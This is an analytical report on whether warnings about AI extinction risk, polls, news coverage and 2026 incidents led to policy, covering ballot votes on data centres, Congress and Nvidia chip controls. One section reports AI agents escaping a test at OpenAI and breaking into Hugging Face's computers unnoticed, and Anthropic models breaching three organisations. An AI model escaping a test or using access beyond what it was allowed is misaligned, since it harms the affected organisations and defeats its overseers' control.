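On June 7, 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. President Biden had signed his executive order on October 30. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests.

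Both governments had begun to act on AI before the extinction statement. Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. The White House called in company heads in early May, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24. The official account of his meeting already mentioned existential threats. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave scientists a reason to write letters and governments a reason to act, so the letters and the government action might both have happened without either influencing the other.

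The March letter and Biden's order shared at least one idea. The letter asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and the order made companies report large computing clusters. Policy researchers had already been discussing such rules for some time, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the letter influenced the order. The letter may still have helped an existing proposal get adopted during what Kingdon calls a policy window.

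President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. But Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government set up around the time of the summit, survived the change of government in 2024. It is now called the AI Security Institute, though it still has no legal power to make companies submit their models for testing. The institute's survival supports the view that a burst of attention is most useful for founding an organisation.

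### What the news said about AI risk

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media of 2023 as flooded with doomsday scenarios and cites a *Time* cover from that June headed "THE END OF HUMANITY". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found much less coverage of existential risk, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, 7.2% mentioned existential risk, while 50.6% mentioned risks to society such as job losses and political deception. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the almost 43,000 articles about AI that the researchers collected.

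Both descriptions could be right, because a flood of coverage that lasted a few weeks may not show up in an average over nearly three years. Nerlich's count of British and international articles can't show how long the flood lasted, because she searched the database on June 8, 2023, nine days after the extinction statement.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI news articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. But in Sweden, articles about short-term risks such as biased facial recognition increased more than articles about long-term risks, and most articles made no central argument about risk, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024).

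The risks that got the most coverage also varied between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each of the three most prominent kinds of risk. An article could mention several.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
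|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Misuse, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, was the most common risk category in four countries, while economic and social harm was the most common in South Africa and the United States. Loss of control fell under unsafe or faulty systems, a category that appeared in about a fifth of articles in Israel and the United States. That category also covers chatbots that don't work well, so its share doesn't measure how often journalists wrote about extinction.

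Right-wing and left-wing American outlets sometimes made opposite complaints about discrimination by AI, which appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets often portrayed conservatives as the victims, and some complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the arrest of Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Right-wing outlets also wrote less about economic and social harm (25.7% of articles, against 36.7% on the left) and more about misuse (43.1%, against 36.2%).

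When these outlets covered unsafe systems, the left-wing ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, and the right-wing ones about AI that could wipe out humanity. In the 27-country study, too, existential risk appeared in more articles from right-wing outlets (9.1%) than from left-wing ones (6.8%). The difference is small, but it is the reverse of the American divide on climate change, and it suggests that preventing extinction from AI had not become a left-wing cause, at least in these articles.

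Neither study could read articles behind a paywall, which excludes many serious newspapers. The right-wing American sample was also small, at roughly 460 articles.

### Polls that say 61% and polls that say 4%

The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future. In April 2023, between the two letters, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. AI came last among the five specific dangers, also behind climate change, pandemics and asteroids.

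Other answers from the same survey show how much depends on the question.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one regulates drugs? | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Do you support a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Is AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years? | 22% yes |
| Within 10 years? | 9% yes |
| How much do you worry about AI's negative effects in daily life? | 72% a little or not at all |

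The 4% counts only the people who put AI first, and someone who chose nuclear war might also have taken the risk from AI seriously. The support for a pause is also a poor measure of commitment, because respondents gave up nothing by saying yes and 48% of them expected AI to do more good than harm.

Later polls found little change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, with no clear rise by autumn 2025. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Americans' answers to Gallup's open-ended question in the first half of 2026 were similar.

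These polls are disappointing for people who hoped warnings would produce a mass movement. They don't show that the warnings had no effect, because there is no comparable public that never heard them. Without them, concern might have fallen as people got used to chatbots.

### Why extinction might be a poor message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tries to explain why the warnings didn't mobilise more people. Its authors are campaigners. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want rules to prevent it, but they argue that, for three psychological reasons, talking about extinction is a bad way to get those rules.

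The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they may dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The evidence for this theory is weaker than the paper suggests. In 2022 a group of laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments with more than 2,000 people and did not find the effect. The large review of fear appeals also found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

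The second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up a great deal, and people who expect steady change will find that unrealistic. But 67% of Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Many seem to accept that this could happen without feeling any urgency about it.

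The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better and engage with it more when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people picture scenes from films, which make the danger look like entertainment.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they apply general psychology to AI without experiments that test these mechanisms directly. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments only partly fit the argument, because headlines about catastrophe did make readers think catastrophe was more plausible. Still, people find a risk plausible much more easily than they act on it.

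### What people searched for

Google searches give a rough measure of how long each warning held the public's interest. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but were low even then. The Bletchley Park summit that November made little difference to search numbers.

Searches for "AI suicide" jumped much higher. They rose in April 2023 after news of a man's suicide in Belgium, in October 2024 after reports about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and most of all in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, increased at the same time.

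The comparison has limits that Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge. Google reports each term relative to the highest point on the chart, so one very high peak makes everything else look flat. Someone who searched for "AI suicide" may have wanted to read about a boy in the news without being interested in policy. But if people avoided reminders of death, they should have avoided this subject too. Any parent can imagine losing a child, so the search data fit the third reason better than the first.

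### Eighteen messages in competition

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the campaigners tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called MaxDiff, stops people from giving every message a high score.

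Of the six message themes, jobs came first overall, children second and existential risk last. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The mental health score depended heavily on one unpopular three-sentence message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

The success of the weapons messages counts against the idea that people can't face a catastrophe, since a weapon of mass destruction could kill millions. But people already know what such a weapon is and who might use it. The extinction messages may have failed because they didn't explain how AI would kill anyone. If so, messages that do explain it could work better.

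MaxDiff also measures only how messages rank against each other. The theme that came last might still persuade people who heard nothing else, and the winner might persuade hardly anyone to sign a petition. Focus groups gave reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

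An average score may also be the wrong measure for a campaign that needs a few very committed people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest concentrating on groups already inclined to act. One such group, which they call "World Guardians", is older, richer and more socially progressive than average, and its members vote regularly and sign petitions. Of these people, 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

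A longer discussion of extinction can change minds, at least among people who choose to attend one. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Seismic paper uses the book's title as an example of a message people will dismiss. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

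The audience was already unusually worried, and the survey had no comparison group and didn't follow up on what people did. But newcomers who had heard the argument at length did not reject it, although terror management theory would predict that they would. A campaign can't offer every voter an evening event like the one at Harvard, and most people will only ever see a headline.

### Can worry about chatbots produce rules for catastrophe?

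Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with jobs, children and relationships, then use the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover larger dangers. A teenager's suicide might lead a legislature to require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability for harm, and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against a system that might escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this approach with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. Schiff's study of Congress offers some support for starting with jobs.

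The obvious objection is that public anger about chatbots will lead only to rules about chatbots. An age limit protects children but does nothing to stop a company from losing control of a powerful system. Even a test before release comes too late if the danger arises while the company is using the system internally. The paper concedes much of this, saying that a campaign could "stall at shallow interventions" that calm the public without giving regulators wider powers, or provoke companies into calling the whole subject a moral panic.

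California passed laws of both kinds in autumn 2025. One requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The other requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. This second law followed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024 and a report he then commissioned from experts; it did not grow out of the chatbot law. Neither law lets the state stop a company from training a system that might be too dangerous.

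## Did the AI incidents of 2026 turn concern into rules?

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company noticed at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

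Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, warning of extinction. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for slower development of the most advanced AI. People who had warned for years about loss of control now had an incident to point to, and the heads of the companies partly agreed with them.

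The break-ins were sudden and widely reported, as focusing events have to be, but they did little harm that the public could see. They produced no images like those of oil-soaked birds after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill. Wiblin's *The Congress that could decide AI* lists an incident that interrupts services ordinary people use among the shocks that might still come.

### What Americans told pollsters in September

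Pollsters quickly asked about the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a mid-month Politico poll, and Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls followed within two weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
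| Politico | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| | | Pause AI or keep developing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
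| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| | | What American AI companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated |

Measured support for slowing AI development depends on the choices a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between a pause, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and further development that could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered both slowing down and stopping, and more people chose to slow down than to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A legislator can't tell from these results how much slower people want development to go, or what they would give up for it.

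These figures can't be compared with the 2023 polls to establish a trend, because the questions differ. For instance, Rethink Priorities set a time limit on the danger, while Politico did not. Showing whether the events of 2026 changed opinion would require answers to the same question from before and after them.

Two of the pollsters had repeated a question, and neither found much change. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin for the difference about four, so the rise could be chance. The Hugging Face break-in was already public by the August poll, so the comparison mainly covers Coxon's resignation and the executives' appeals, which 69% of respondents said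 they had followed.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse, little changed since March. But a question about daily life may miss a new fear of catastrophe, and Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for its question on human survival. It is safest to conclude that the public was already pessimistic about AI before July and remained so.

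Even after the summer's stories about runaway agents, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

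Concern crossed party lines but was stronger among Democrats. Politico found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters were also more likely to support a pause, by 58% to 44%. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP that AI was developing too fast. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% considered the warnings marketing.

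### A voluntary accord and a stalled Congress

President Trump didn't share the public's wish for a slower pace. At the United Nations that September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The next day Quinnipiac reported that 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

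Congress had little time to do more, since the House was in recess until November. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the election was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek passage of a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their AI. He would ask the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Kennedy thought this was the only feasible idea in the near term, and said any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

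A shortage of proposals was not the reason. The most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, dates from June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists many others.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage in November |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June, under revision |
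| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency is in place | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Planned for the new Congress |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers | Proposed |

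In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals had come together, but the politics had not joined them. The superintelligence ban written by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or help design weapons of mass destruction. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents had already shown in July. Even some allies held back. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

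The most relevant state laws came before the incidents, so the incidents can't have caused them. California passed its law on the most powerful AI models in 2025. New York had finalised a similar law, the RAISE Act, by April 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

### Forty votes against data centres

On November 3, voters in dozens of American towns and counties decided whether to allow data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Published counts of the results differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 33 restrictions passed out of 45 measures. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gave at least 33 out of 41, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) gave a total of nearly 40 measures. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gave 46 out of 47.

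The counts differ mostly because people made them at different times and counted different things. The lowest figures date from the morning after the vote, when some places had not reported any results. The highest covers the whole year. Bonatesta (2026) gives a breakdown that reconciles them in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters decided six measures earlier in the year and 41 on November 3, with three more due in December, for a total of 50. The side that wanted limits won all six early votes and 40 of the 41 on November 3.

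Winning did not always mean passing something. Some measures asked voters to approve a data centre, so the opponents won when the measure failed.

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a complete ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement against data centres | 2 |
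| Refused a rezoning or other permission | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement in favour of data centres | 7 |
| Rejected a limit on development | 1 |

Some commentators missed this distinction. Crowell & Moring wrote that voters had passed more than 40 restrictions, but voters approved only 27 that day and at most 33 over the year. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, wrote that 21 had passed in Ohio. Bonatesta counted 21 contests there, of which 15 ended in an approved restriction and six in the defeat of a measure that favoured data centres. The New Republic's headline is even less accurate, since places in only three states, California, Florida and Ohio, voted for a complete ban. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted against data centres, but all the Illinois measures were advisory.

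The result is still lopsided after a careful count, but we can't learn much from it about dangerous AI, because none of the measures concerned what a data centre's computers do. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Such a cap applies equally to a centre that streams films and one that trains an AI system its makers can't control. Other measures dealt with the size of the buildings, the loss of farmland and residents' say in decisions.

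Local votes to limit data centres may not slow down the leading AI developers. A company that loses a vote in Ohio can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute points to a $15 billion expansion that Google announced in Malaysia. The limits may even help companies that already have capacity. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to face less new competition and perhaps to charge higher rents.

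Anger at data centres also came before the incidents. Fortune (2025) reported after the elections of November 2025 that the issue seemed to have resonated with voters, and cited a September 2025 poll in which only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. By late August 2026, PBS News Hour's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) described opposition to them as uniting voters. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. The break-in at Hugging Face may have added to the anger, but people had plenty of other reasons to vote as they did.

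### One exit-poll question, several interpretations

The strongest evidence that AI mattered in the congressional elections is an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded from the poll that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

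The question asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% includes people worried about extinction, people worried about their electricity bills, and presumably some who wanted more data centres. Voters could also call every issue a major factor. When an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, cited by the Cato Institute, asked for the single most important issue in their vote for Congress, less than 1% named AI and data centres. Gallup's voters placed them tenth out of 11 issues, just above climate change. Polls on climate change have long shown the same gap between concern and salience.

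State figures from the exit polls support the same conclusion. The share of voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Ohio had just held about half the country's votes on data centres, and its winning Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, had made opposition to them central to his campaign. If local fights had produced the high national figure, Ohio should have stood out. Its near-average result could mean that worry about AI is spread evenly across the country, or that slightly more than half of voters will say almost any familiar subject matters a lot if asked.

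Agreement between news outlets is weaker evidence than it seems, because outlets that share a survey will report similar figures whether or not its questions were good. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), for example, used a poll that one firm conducted for several organisations. The poll covered tens of thousands of voters and had a margin of error of only 0.6 points.

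Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Politico, 2026) presented this as a rebuke to the AI industry and to politicians who sided with it. The article lists Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned against data centres and won. It also lists big spenders on losing campaigns. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats took nearly every statewide race. A new campaign group close to the industry spent $4.8 million to help a Republican senator in South Carolina keep her seat, but she lost.

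But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, including in places where nobody had campaigned on data centres, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that national conditions were strongly against Republicans. To show that the issue won votes, someone would have to compare candidates who used it with similar candidates who didn't. Some politicians have an obvious interest in acting before anyone makes that comparison. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-leads a pro-regulation campaign group, already calls AI safety a litmus test for 2028.

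CBS News (2026) gave a simpler explanation based on its exit poll, calling the election a referendum on Trump. Voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats, and most disapproved of his tariffs and his military action against Iran. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which drew on the same poll, found that large majorities opposed having a data centre in their own community. Most Republicans were opposed too, but their opposition did not outweigh party loyalty, and they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

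That second report also found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. This suggests that people were not only protecting their neighbourhoods. The data centres may have given them a way to vote on a technology they distrusted when nothing else on the ballot did. But general distrust of AI includes worries about jobs, children and misinformation as well as loss of control, so it can't be read as support for any particular safety law.

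Wiblin wants strict rules on superintelligence and might be expected to see a mandate for them, but he thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans. The Cato Institute, which opposes such rules, says AI was on many voters' minds but wasn't a defining issue. The evidence fits these similar judgements better than it fits Politico's. The election was mainly a vote against the governing party, and anger at data centres was a real but secondary part of it. Very little in the results concerns the danger Coxon warned about.

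### The new Congress and its committees

An election can still lead to AI laws that few people voted for, because the winners decide how to interpret the result. Wiblin believes the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did the most to build support in Congress for action. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise the rest of Congress. Several incoming members, including Scott Wiener, who wrote some of California's AI laws, have their own detailed proposals.

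The incidents may also have made an existing bill stronger. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on November 19. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose how they use AI to build better AI. It would override only weaker state laws. But Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the original bill with her, had not agreed to the changes by December 1. If the stronger bill loses its Republican sponsor, it may be less likely to become law than the original was, particularly since the president can veto it.

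Congress was also arguing about who would write the rules. AI touches the work of many committees, and *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes proposals for a special panel to coordinate them. Some Democrats about to take over existing committees worried that the panel would complicate work they had already begun. Semafor reported that others were lobbying against a House panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Such disputes can decide whether a bill gets a hearing in time, though voters don't follow them.

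In the first large Senate vote after the election that touched on AI, senators voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance a bill that would change federal permits for building projects and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election didn't inspire it, but it matches voters' complaints far more closely than a ban on superintelligence does.

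Wiblin therefore looks to steps that can get around a veto. Congress can hold hearings, for example, and make company staff answer questions under oath. The Senate can refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it rejects. Members can also attach rules to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. They were already using that last method in the autumn of 2026, for a measure that had advanced because of a very different kind of news.

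### How a scandal helped chip controls

On October 29 the *New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a close relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials believed to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's AI chips and was already under investigation over whether it had helped send restricted chips to China. Huang admitted the affair on November 8 and resigned four days later. The board reinstated Huang on November 23 after Trump lobbied it. China denies the allegations about the woman, and Huang told senators that he had never given her confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

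The story had a famous man, a betrayal, a possible spy and a president who intervened. Accounts of export licences or of AI agents in a test environment could not compete with it for attention. Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to turn the attention to policy at a televised hearing on December 3. She said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wanted to know how he had increased profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

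Legislators had already drafted the measures they wanted. In January, a House committee had voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Two related bills were also pending. One would make sellers track where exported chips are, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. On November 23, the defence bill that the House had passed still contained no comparable measures.

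By December 3 the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach all three. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person to approve, shortly before he opened the hearing. The package had not yet passed, but Congress has approved a defence bill every year for half a century.

A similar effort had failed a year earlier. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had tried to use the 2025 defence bill to give American companies the first right to buy AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against the provision with support from the White House, and negotiators removed it. In December 2026 Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him.

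The comparison suggests that the scandal made a difference, but other things had also changed. Republicans had lost the election. On November 19, a House chairman released Commerce Department records showing that the department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May. The measures would also cost Nvidia less than they would have a year earlier, since the company had stopped selling its most advanced permitted chip to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from there. American CFC producers were in a similar position after the aerosol ban.

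Nvidia announced new controls on its chips before any law required them, although an industry group that includes the company had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require overseas firms that rent out its chips to install software that can report their location. It also created a chief compliance officer position and a board committee on export controls. Lawmakers weren't satisfied, and one House chairman said after hearing from the company's general counsel that Nvidia seemed to have had the controls of a video-game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

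This activity advanced controls on exports to China but did nothing directly about unsafe AI in the United States. Wiblin thinks tighter controls would help the United States negotiate an AI treaty with China if it ever wants one, but any such benefit is some way off. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the senators' next step, which also followed the scandal, was to authorise a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

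### How the three views have fared so far

People who think governments act only under pressure would have expected the incidents to change little unless voters punished inaction, and that is roughly what happened. Most Americans favoured slower AI development in September, but hardly anyone ranked it as their top issue, and Congress adjourned without passing a law. Where voters could decide directly, as on data centres, they imposed rules at once. Nvidia's experience is the strongest evidence for this view and for Culpepper's finding about business and salience. Its lobbyists won in 2025, when few people were paying attention, but were losing by December 2026, when the hearing was on television. However, the chip bills fit the view less neatly because the pressure behind them came from a sex and spying scandal, which campaigners cannot arrange.

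Five months is too short to test whether the alarm will fade before anyone builds something lasting, as those who trust institutions more than attention would have predicted. The two repeated poll questions show no decline in concern up to September, but by late November politicians were talking about Huang, and the break-in at Hugging Face was four months old. The measures so far are mostly fragile. The White House accord depends on the companies' goodwill, and the House caucus can advise but not regulate. Some of the local votes may outlast both. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, but three moratoriums in Maine will expire after six months.

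The events of autumn 2026 fit one version of the argument that alarm sends effort to the wrong dangers better than another. Critics of doomsday talk said it would distract from present harms. But two months after the loudest warnings yet, voters were restricting data centres over electricity and water while Congress worked on consumers' bills. Present harms plainly kept the public's attention, although nobody knows how much more they would have received without the warnings. The autumn fits better with the version that says officials and voters respond to whatever upsets people most. None of the limits that voters approved in November would have prevented the July break-in. Whether the limits were a mistake depends on what people wanted from them, and they may have satisfied a resident who voted to keep a data centre off nearby farmland.
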